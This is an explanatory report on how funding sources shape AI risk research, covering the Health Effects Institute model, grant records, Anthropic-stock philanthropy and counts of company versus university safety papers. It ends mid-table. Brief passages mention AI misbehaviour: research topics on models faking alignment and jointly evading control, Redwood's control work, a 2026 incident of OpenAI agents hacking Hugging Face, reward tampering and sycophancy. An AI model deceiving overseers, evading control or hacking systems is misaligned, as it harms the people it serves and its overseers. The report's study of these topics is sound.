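In 1977 the United States Congress required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The industry and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other's research. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls the result "dueling, defensive science". In 1980 the two sides set up the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit organisation in Boston, and agreed to share the cost of its core work equally.

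Greenbaum, then the institute's president, explained its rules in the National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023). The funders approve the board's members but not the two scientific committees it appoints. One committee selects and oversees the studies, and the other, which has no part in the research, reviews the results. Nobody on the research committee may work for the EPA or the core industry funders. The institute publishes every result, positive or negative, with the reviewers' commentary, and takes no position on policy.

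The best evidence that this works comes from results the institute's industry funders had reason to dislike. In the late 1990s the EPA proposed a standard for fine particles in the air, based largely on two studies, including Harvard's Six Cities Study. Industry, Congress and the EPA asked for a new analysis of the data, and the institute's analysis confirmed the original conclusions. More recently it funded three studies of low levels of particle pollution, covering about 100 million people in the United States, Canada and Europe. All three found associations with harm to health. The institute has also published results that industry would welcome, such as a trial that found few effects of ozone on the hearts of older adults.

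The institute has been slow at times. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1980s review, counted 49 projects under way and only four completed. Its reanalysis did not settle the argument over the Six Cities data, which a congressional committee subpoenaed from the EPA in 2013. Much of the published account of the institute's success comes from its own president. There is also little research to compare it with, because studies of remedies for funding bias deal overwhelmingly with disclosure, according to *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest*.

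The rules protect the findings from funders better than they protect the agenda. The funders can't choose the researchers or edit their reports, but they do help set the priorities in each five-year plan, along with scientists and environmental groups. Greenbaum said the studies of low-level pollution went ahead at the funders' urging. The two main funders want different things, so neither can easily keep a question off the agenda alone, but this doesn't protect a question that both would rather avoid.

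The Health Effects Institute has been funded for more than 40 years. The EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records a federal grant of $25 million for 2015 to 2020, and the institute's *Energy Research Program* (2025) describes how it has extended the model to oil and gas. The Office of Technology Assessment, which also answered to two opposing sides, lost its budget after 23 years. One difference is that the law required vehicle makers to produce evidence about emissions, so they needed research that a regulator would believe.

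### Measuring the same effects in AI research

Nobody could currently calculate a Cochrane-style ratio for AI risk research. Drug trials have a written protocol, a comparison group and an outcome chosen in advance, and most AI risk research has none of these. One team may test whether a model will deceive its users in an invented scenario, while another argues from theory that future models will. There is no agreed way to decide which result is more "favourable", and no pool of similar studies to average.

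Michaely and Womack's comparison would transfer better. If several AI companies ran the same safety tests on their own models and on their rivals', a tendency to judge their own models more leniently would produce a gap between the two sets of results, whatever the general quality of the tests. A gap could also appear without bias, because a company may have trained its model to avoid exactly the faults it knows how to test for.

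The rail and budget studies depended on knowing whether the forecaster would benefit from a high or a low forecast. A rail promoter, for example, wants high passenger numbers. But an AI company may want to sound cautious to regulators and ambitious to investors, and a forecast of very powerful AI can serve either purpose. The studies also needed many forecasts with known outcomes, which forecasts of human extinction can't provide. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend correcting railway forecasts by comparing them with similar past projects, but human extinction has no similar past events to use for comparison.

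Fabbri's method is the easiest to apply to AI because it needs only a list of studies with their topics and funders, not their outcomes. However, it misses any research that companies don't publish.

An AI version of the Health Effects Institute would also need AI companies to give it access to their models, whereas researchers can measure air pollution without a carmaker's permission.

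## Grant records: who pays for work on AI risk

Fabbri's method requires a list of topics and funders, and grant records provide part of it. Some foundations also publish the topics they want proposals on, which are the most direct evidence of what a funder wants to know.

### Who was paying in 2026

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, compares the main philanthropic funders as of mid-2026. The table below lists the money they gave in 2025, some of it estimated, and the money they are expected to give in 2026, based on evidence of varying quality.

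| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | Projection |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | First half of the year, doubled |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Middle of a planned $20m to $40m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | The funder's stated plan |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate |
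| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate from partial announcements |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m | Projection |

Coefficient accounts for about three-quarters of the 2025 column and a little over half of the 2026 column. Both shares are rough, because some money appears in two rows when these funders give to one another, and Coefficient's $400 million covers only the 226 grants it made public. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from about May 2026, a Coefficient employee expected roughly $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year.

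Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His listed priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's work on AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. The last is a deployment harm, and the foundation's wealth depends on a company whose product many young people use.

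The early donors gave much less. Thiel's gifts came first, and in 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk. The whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency then worth $665 million, and in 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million before the exchange behind it collapsed. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The figures for 2023 and 2025 may not cover exactly the same grants, but that wouldn't come close to explaining the rise to $400 million.

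Governments started funding this work late. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute. The US National Science Foundation planned $20 million in AI safety grants for 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that government institutes had struggled to keep staff (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

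Philanthropic funding also influences governments through the tests that governments use. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists two sets of test questions that the foundation helped pay for, Cybench for hacking and LAB-Bench for biology. Evaluators now use both to examine new models before release. A government institute may therefore receive no money from Coefficient and still measure the dangers that Coefficient thought worth measuring.

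Company spending is the largest gap in these records. One outside estimate, based on guesses about team sizes and salaries around 2023, is that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller firm Conjecture together spent $32 million a year on their safety teams, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It used a figure of 164 employees for Anthropic, which now has about 5,300, so it is no guide to current spending. Companies' grants to outsiders are easier to find. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants were worth $10 million, as was a fund set up by an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

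Anthropic has committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Job losses are a harm of deploying AI, so the commitment shows that Anthropic does not simply avoid unwelcome subjects. But the money pays for remedies as well as research, and Anthropic itself chose the subject.

### What Open Philanthropy asked for

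In early 2025, Open Philanthropy published *A Call for AI Safety Research*, offering about $40 million over five months for technical work. It named 21 topics, marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for three others.

| Group | Favourites | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking models to find weaknesses | Inputs that make a model misbehave; tests of whether models could jointly evade human control; hidden faults planted to test safety methods; alternatives to training on such attacks | Erasing dangerous knowledge |
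| Sophisticated misbehaviour | Models that fake good behaviour in training; hidden meanings in a model's written reasoning | Whether models have stable values; whether they can hide dangerous behaviour; whether they trick human raters |
| Looking inside models | Practical uses of what researchers find there | Monitoring internal activity; identifying what it represents; simplified models for study; moving more reasoning into words; benchmarks for this research; more transparent designs (high bar) |
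| Trust based on theory | Estimating the chance of very rare misbehaviour | Why training produces the behaviour it does |
| Other approaches | None | Clearer thinking about the risks of powerful AI (high bar); new ideas for controlling superintelligence (high bar) |

Nearly every topic on the list concerns a model's behaviour or inner workings. None is about the people who use models, the workers they replace, the companies that sell them or the governments that buy them. A researcher could win a grant for showing that a chatbot deceives its raters, but no topic covers how months of talking to a chatbot affect its users.

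The foundation covered some of those subjects elsewhere. It directed other applicants to separate requests on AI governance and on measuring what models can do, and its earlier call on the real-world effects of language models had led to LEAP. A topic's absence from one request is therefore weak evidence that the foundation had no interest in it.

In its technical list, Open Philanthropy discouraged most proposals for conceptual work on how serious the risks are and encouraged experiments on how to detect or prevent them. It may have discouraged conceptual work because such work is hard to do well, or because it already considered the danger plausible enough to act on. The foundation also said the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to two scenarios, one in which AI systems about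 as capable as people develop harmful goals and one in which AI systems far surpass people. Someone who doubted both scenarios could still have applied, but would have had trouble making that connection.

The priorities for governance go back further. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written around the end of 2020, describes a focus on "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. The foundation wanted four things:

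- research into how AI might develop and which policies would help
- research and advocacy for the few goals it already believed in, such as better ways to verify that an advanced system is safe
- scholarships and other support for people entering the field
- advice to governments and companies

The funder was willing to pay for work on more immediate problems if that work improved the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. A study of biased hiring software could qualify on those grounds, but not solely because of the harm to job applicants.

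The foundation also avoided policies that might backfire, a problem it called sign uncertainty. In its hypothetical example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise has no effect, so it is worth 40 units on average, at $25,000 a unit. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm cuts the average to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, at $50,000 each. One of its real examples was tighter regulation, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might move development to countries with lower safety standards.

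This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, but it predictably favours studying a contested policy over campaigning for it, and the funder decides which policies count as contested by its own estimate of the possible harm. The post lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020. Many went to universities and to think tanks that work on national security, including RAND, and one went to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group.

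### Redwood Research

Redwood Research is the one clear case in Coefficient's record of research that suddenly became useful. The non-profit works on AI control, which means designing safeguards that hold even if a model actively tries to get around them. Coefficient helped it get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. That was almost as much as Coefficient had offered for all 21 topics earlier in the year, and slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave all its grantees that year.

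In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. According to Smith, Redwood was one of the two main groups OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. Berger says Redwood and similar organisations "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

The case fits the theory of under-demanded questions well. For years there was little commercial demand for an outside organization that studied how AI agents might evade control, because the danger was speculative and no company wanted to advertise it. When the danger became real, OpenAI needed the expertise within days or weeks, and nobody could have developed it that quickly.

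One success does not show that the foundation's grants were good on average, and the funder has good reason to cite Redwood as an example. OpenAI might also have managed with its own staff and a conventional security firm. The case better supports the claim that a funder's agenda determines which emergencies a society is prepared for. Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals listed tests of AI control among its eight favoured topics, but nothing in it would have prepared anyone to investigate a hiring system found to discriminate against millions of people.

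There is probably a selection effect too, since Open Philanthropy could fund people who already thought an AI system might work against its makers.

### Money that depends on AI share prices

Much of the money expected in the next few years is in shares of the companies whose products the grantees study. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith in the late summer that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would spend around $40 billion a year, or four to five times as much as the Gates Foundation. This projection covered giving to every cause, and it assumed that both companies would list in 2026.

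Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November IPO, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called the largest public offering in history. OpenAI had ruled out a 2026 listing in September, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company was prioritizing safety. By 1 December, OpenAI was aiming to list in the first half of 2027 and trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

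The table values Anthropic's commitments at the offer price of $83 a share, using the share counts and estimates that Canelakes reports.

| Commitment | Value at $83 a share | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | The company has transferred the shares but has set no timetable for grants |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20bn | Pledged; the total is an outside estimate |
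| Anthropic's match of employees' pledges | $46bn | Promised, at up to three shares for each one an employee gives |
| Seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112bn | "Voluntary, revocable" and not legally binding |

A tenth of the total would be about $25 billion a year, but hardly any of it is available yet. Dina (2026) noted in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. None of the four commitments sets aside a specific portion for AI risk.

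Anthropic's founders kept their giving pledge at 80% throughout 2026, but its dollar value rose with the company's valuation. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledge at $37.8 billion. Sataua's (2026) *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* gave the higher figure in its title by late October. At the offer price a month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion.

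The value can fall just as quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their third day at $87.64. Each $1 change in the share price changes the combined value of the four commitments by about $3 billion, so a $10 drop would remove about $30 billion, more than fifty times what all the funders in the first table gave in 2025.

This puts donors in a similar position to the company in the worked example, which lost money when the public learned of a hazard. Suppose a charity funded by gifts of Anthropic stock finds that the company's main product is seriously unsafe. Publishing the finding could reduce both the company's sales and the donors' future gifts. Donors can weaken this link by exchanging their shares for other assets once the rules allow them to sell. No grant record shows that anyone has dropped a study for this reason.

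Coefficient has its own ties to Anthropic, though Berger says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in the company. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), they moved their stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 so as not to profit personally. If the non-profit still holds the shares, its budget rises and falls with the company's value. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

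Groups that might check Anthropic's safety claims face the same difficulty. The company's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in it, but Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of non-profit that might do the reviewing. However, METR, a leading evaluator, refuses money from AI companies and their executives.

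### The case for philanthropy, and its critics

Berger argues that philanthropy should pay for things that have a strong ethical case but no majority of voters behind them and no market to supply them. He gives AI safety, farm animals and global health as examples. He thinks governments move too slowly on AI, and he says of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

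Coefficient Giving has paid for answers to some questions for which there is too little demand. One of its grantees, Epoch AI, publishes data on the computing power and cost behind new models. Coefficient Giving notes that there is often little commercial incentive to produce such figures, though governments and newspapers rely on them.

The argument is less helpful for choosing among neglected subjects. Thousands of questions have neither majority support nor a market, and donors must use their own judgement to pick a few. Berger explains Open Philanthropy's early interest in AI as a bet on an unlikely but enormous outcome. A donor who cared most about harms that were already certain could accept everything he says about the role of philanthropy and still fund entirely different subjects.

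Coefficient concedes part of this. In October 2025 it acknowledged that it and Good Ventures supplied "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and it asked other donors to correct its blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to recognise that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and that a smaller fund had supported some of that work in the meantime. It also said that Good Ventures was a poor fit for some groups, including conservative ones that might do useful work on AI policy. Berger has since said he doesn't expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" as new donors arrive.

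One group of critics, many of them in the AI industry, thinks this money has made catastrophe look more likely than it is. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer and longtime critic of the AI safety movement, has mapped nearly $3 billion of its funding. Such totals are easy to misread because they may combine many years, mix pledges with payments, or count a dollar twice when one funder passes it to another. In 2022, for instance, Open Philanthropy provided about 40% of the money in the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals.

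The critics are right that the money has greatly increased the amount of research on catastrophic risk, which is an agenda effect. A large number of papers about a danger can also make it seem better established than it is. Grant totals don't show whether the papers exaggerate, which is a question about findings. The sums are modest by some standards. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropies spent about 20 times as much on limiting climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024. Anthropic raised about 150 times as much in one share sale as the funders in the first table gave in 2025.

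Other critics complain that funders avoid people who want AI development to stop. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, called it reasonable to suspect that groups like hers would receive little of the money from sales of Anthropic stock. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing AI companies down, and donors who hold shares in those companies might find that approach especially easy to accept.

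Coefficient's reasoning about sign uncertainty could also have led it to the same decision. A campaign to stop AI might produce a treaty or give less careful developers the lead, and a funder that took the second possibility seriously would hesitate regardless of what it owned. Tallinn's priorities show that not all donors shun restrictions on AI. But his fund is less than a tenth the size of Coefficient's AI programme, so a group that Coefficient rejects has few other sources of large grants.

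A third complaint is about who makes the decisions. The head of an advocacy group that had relied on these donors looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found essentially nobody who had made grants at a foundation outside the effective altruism movement. He also counted about four people with research backgrounds for every political advocate, and suggested that this helped explain why the funders preferred research to advocacy. In his experience, unlike many traditional foundations, these funders did not score applications against written criteria, which made it hard to tell whether a grant served the funder's goals or only appealed to its staff.

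He wanted more money for work like his own, so he was not neutral, but he sent his findings to the five funders before publishing them and reported that none of their corrections affected his main point. The foundation's remark about its evaluators' familiarity with certain topics supports him, as does an exchange under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A Coefficient employee named four colleagues to show that the foundation hires people early in their careers, and a reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

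### Refusals, mixed grants and unread applications

Grant lists can't settle the argument about PauseAI because they omit refusals and the reasons for them. Occasionally someone publishes some of this missing information. A December 2024 post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, listed work that Open Philanthropy was not funding, or not fully funding. The reasons varied widely, though in a grant list they would all look like a lack of interest. Foundations cannot legally contribute to political campaigns. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, fell below Open Philanthropy's standard for value.

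A published grant record may contain little about the questions the grant paid for. When Open Philanthropy listed its 37 governance grants, it had to guess how much of each had gone to governance. For 11 of them it guessed less than 35%, because the recipients also worked on other subjects. Totals by topic that include such grants are therefore less exact than they look.

The recruitment post describes another reason for gaps, unrelated to what a funder wants. Coefficient's staff didn't have enough time to investigate ways to spend all its money. Each new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year. Some organisations it rated highly were waiting in a queue. A question can therefore go unstudied because nobody has had time to read the proposal, even when there is a willing funder, a capable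 researcher and enough money.

Coefficient has responded by relying less on applications. Its staff increasingly identify gaps, recruit founders to start organisations that fill them, and help those organisations grow. They closed a request for proposals to make time for this. Their wish list included a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and technology for checking compliance with AI agreements. Companies might be reluctant to fund these themselves. But founders recruited this way start with the funder's question, while researchers who answer a call for proposals can at least suggest questions the funder had not thought of.

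## Publication counts: what companies and universities study

Grant records show little about the safety research that AI companies do themselves. But the companies publish some of it, and anyone can sort those papers by topic and compare them with university papers.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and come from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). It classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. A peer-reviewed version with the same title (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data.

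### Choosing and sorting the papers

Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, a free research database, which the team searched for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex had nothing from Anthropic, so they added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They didn't do the same for Meta, so they probably undercounted its output.

To find the safety papers, they kept those whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "testing", which removed about half. They then used an OpenAI model to check whether each remaining paper really concerned safety, and dropped most of them. A model also put each safety paper into one of eight categories:

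- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- interpretability and transparency
- privacy and security
- ethics and bias
- policy and governance
- the safety of AI agents
- risks after deployment, such as addictive or manipulative products

Many papers have authors from several institutions, so each institution got credit for its share of the authors. A paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this measure the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527.

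### Small shares on deployment harms

The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than the universities did, 17% (255 papers) compared with 12% (438). The companies' largest safety topics were testing and alignment, and their smallest were agents, policy and risks after deployment. Ethics and bias were far more prominent in the universities' most cited work than in the companies'.

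Between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025, the companies' output on testing and alignment grew quickly, while their attention to bias declined. OpenAI's early papers had discussed how people misused its released models, and Strauss and colleagues think research on extinction risks and profitable applications has replaced such work. The total number of generative AI papers seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back research to keep its competitive edge. Several universities' counts fell too, so company secrecy can't fully explain the decline.

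The team also searched all the papers, not only those about safety, for words linked to eight high-risk uses or harms. The percentages below are shares of each group's generative AI papers.

| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
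| Persuasion, addiction, flattery and reward hacking | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| All eight | 217 (6%) | 67 (4%) |

At the universities' overall rate, the companies would have published about 93 papers on these subjects instead of 67, or roughly five more a year in total. This overall difference is small, but the differences on individual subjects are larger and go in both directions. Relative to their size, the companies published less than half as much as the universities on medicine and misinformation, and twice as much on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors. Without hallucinations and coding errors, the shares are about 5% for universities and 3% for companies.

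Commercial incentives could well produce this pattern, because hallucinations make a product less useful to paying customers, while misinformation mostly harms other people. The result for medicine has a simpler explanation, since several of the universities have medical schools.

The keyword search was crude. The terms listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about patients that used none of those words. It also picked up many papers that had little to do with harm, and only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research. The team found no papers on addiction or on the relationships people form with chatbots, although Character.AI was already facing lawsuits alleging that its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

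*We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary for general readers, says that 96% of the companies' "safety" output stops before deployment. The project's data don't support this, because the remaining 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety.

### Matching topics to incentives

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) was an earlier attempt to connect what companies publish with what they gain from it. The researchers worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and wanted to help other funders avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. They found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024, on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents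 or misuse. They left out work on reducing risks from systems already in use, so their count can't be used to check the low shares for deployment.

| Approach | Papers | Expected change in company effort |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Remains common |
| Understanding models' inner workings | 19 | Remains common |
| Coping with unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Remains common |
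| Safety evaluations | 9 | Remains common |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some growth |
| Honesty | 3 | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little growth |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Some growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Little growth |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Little growth |
| Controlling untrusted models | 0 | Some growth |

They judged the incentives by how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback did well on all three because it makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to produce material that regulations may forbid, and much more helpful.

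Delaney and colleagues thought companies had reasons to avoid work on model organisms of misalignment, which are simple models that researchers deliberately build with a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to test safety techniques. This work might alarm the public, encourage new regulation and expose a company to liability by showing that it knew of a danger. The company in the worked example had the same reason to avoid a public study. Even so, Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach.

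Multi-agent safety research covers harm from AI systems interacting with one another, as when trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010. It can be hard to tell whose system was at fault, so each company has less reason to pay for prevention. Safety by design means replacing today's way of building AI with one that offers stronger safety guarantees, ideally mathematical proofs. This work is long-term, may not succeed, and would do little for current products.

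The same three people counted the papers and judged the incentives, so the counts could have influenced their judgement. They left the beliefs of the companies' leaders and staff out of their analysis, though they acknowledged that Anthropic's values might explain its many papers on models' inner workings better than its commercial interests do. The gaps depend on very few papers. DeepMind had published relevant work on cooperation between AI agents, but the count excluded it for reasons such as a first author from another institution or a title without the right keywords.

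The evidence on whether the gaps have closed is only partial. Strauss and colleagues, whose data extend eight months later and include two more companies, still found research on the safety of AI agents "notably absent" at companies. Their alignment category combines research on deceptive models with many other topics, and they have no category for safety by design, so their count can't show whether the amount of research on either has changed.

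Other funders had begun to pay for some of this work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had put £59 million into one version of safety by design by 2024. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals favoured research on models that fake good behaviour in training, an idea close to model organisms. But money isn't always the main obstacle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading advocate of the theoretical side of safety by design, moved away from that work because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

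### Papers with company money

Companies can also influence universities' agendas if university researchers build on company papers. In the 2020–2025 data, company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) uses acknowledgements to identify who paid for the research, rather than who employed the authors. It covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. From 2018 to 2022, about 10% of papers acknowledged company money and 51% acknowledged only public or non-profit funders. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

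They also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages exaggerate the difference, and the medians are better evidence. The percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. (An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each.) A group with five times as many papers of equal quality would have a higher h-index, but not five times higher, because the citation threshold rises too. The calculation therefore favours small groups, and there were about a fifth as many company-funded papers as papers with other funding.

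There is only weak evidence that company-funded research is inward-looking and neglects older work. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than average, but papers in the other two groups cited their own group at even higher rates relative to average. The works that company-funded papers cited were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 for papers with other funding and 5.03 for unfunded ones, a difference of about three months at most.

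Gnewuch and Ruas did not examine safety topics, and their data stop in the year ChatGPT appeared. Papers can also be cited more because they are useful than because they influenced ideas, as with the paper introducing PyTorch, a programming library from Meta that much of the field uses. Still, if the most cited safety papers come from companies and are mostly about alignment and testing, newcomers may well conclude that those are the field's main problems.

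### Who holds the deployment data

AI companies can see what users ask, how models answer, which safety filters activate and which incidents staff report. Outsiders mostly rely on databases of incidents that reached the press, a few collections of chat logs, and their own tests of public models. Strauss and colleagues think companies have a rational motive for secrecy, since detailed logs could expose them to lawsuits by revealing bias, privacy leaks or manipulation.

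Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare technology companies to oil and gas companies in a world where no one else had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. Most industries must decide to study the effects of their products, but digital products collect data on their users automatically. Technology companies are therefore more likely than most to come across harm in the course of ordinary business.

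Even when a company shares data, outsiders may be unable to find the harm that the company can find. Meta agreed to give four laboratories data on teenagers' use of its platforms, on condition that they did not ask what content the teenagers had seen or shared. Yet Meta's own research suggested that content mattered, finding that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for others. Privacy is a serious reason to protect records of what teenagers see and share, but without them the laboratories can't detect harm from particular kinds of content.

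Even an AI company may see only some of the ways people use its models. Other businesses build products on them and may add their own instructions and safeguards. Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, covered people using Anthropic's own app but not the customers of businesses that build on its models.

Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of access. University researchers would get limited samples, accredited auditors would get more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand records. Companies that shared data would receive some legal protection, as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions.

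### Agenda effects or comparative advantage

Companies may concentrate on alignment because it serves their interests, which would be an agenda effect. But they also have the most advanced models and the computing power to experiment on them, so universities could sensibly leave alignment to companies and choose subjects that need less equipment. Comparative advantage could therefore produce the same counts.

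Comparative advantage explains the shortage of company papers on deployment less well. Companies have the best data on how people use AI, so if each side did what it was best placed to do, companies would publish more on the subject than universities. Privacy concerns may discourage them, but those concerns didn't stop Meta from publishing studies that linked Facebook to longer life, higher voter turnout and support after bereavement. Those findings may all be true, but they give an incomplete account of the platform's effects.

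AI companies also choose what to disclose from their records. Strauss and colleagues found that company disclosures focus almost exclusively on malicious users and rarely cover harm from ordinary commercial use. Anthropic, for example, has described recruitment fraud, malware and political bot networks that used its models. In these cases the user is mainly to blame. Misuse may also be easier to recognise, and reporting it helps other companies defend themselves.

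Universities have funders too, so they are not a neutral standard. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. Only 6% of the universities' papers were on the eight high-risk subjects, so something other than company incentives must keep these subjects rare. Likely causes include the lack of data and the cost of studying people.

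Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, their term for a focus on human extinction that they think spread from companies to university centres. Either would increase the number of alignment papers, so the counts can't show which matters more. The researchers themselves belong to a project that argues for more disclosure by AI companies, and the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation funded the study.

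Their categories also affect the result. They defined alignment as work done before deployment, so no alignment paper could count as deployment research. They listed sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, as a deployment risk, but put several papers on it under alignment. One Anthropic paper from 2024 described a model that learned to tamper with its own reward. Delaney and colleagues discussed the paper as research on power-seeking, while the later team listed it among papers on sycophancy.

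Paper counts are also a poor measure of what a company knows or does, as sycophancy shows. Anthropic researchers had published on the problem by 2023. In spring 2025, users complained that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model had made it sycophantic. OpenAI admitted that it had no specific deployment tests for sycophancy, and said that research under way at the company on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not yet become part of its release process.

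A better comparison would sort research subjects by whether outsiders can study them and by whether the findings are likely to hurt the company. The table shows how many papers to expect from companies, relative to universities, under each explanation.

| | Answer likely to help the company | Answer likely to hurt the company |
|---|---|---|
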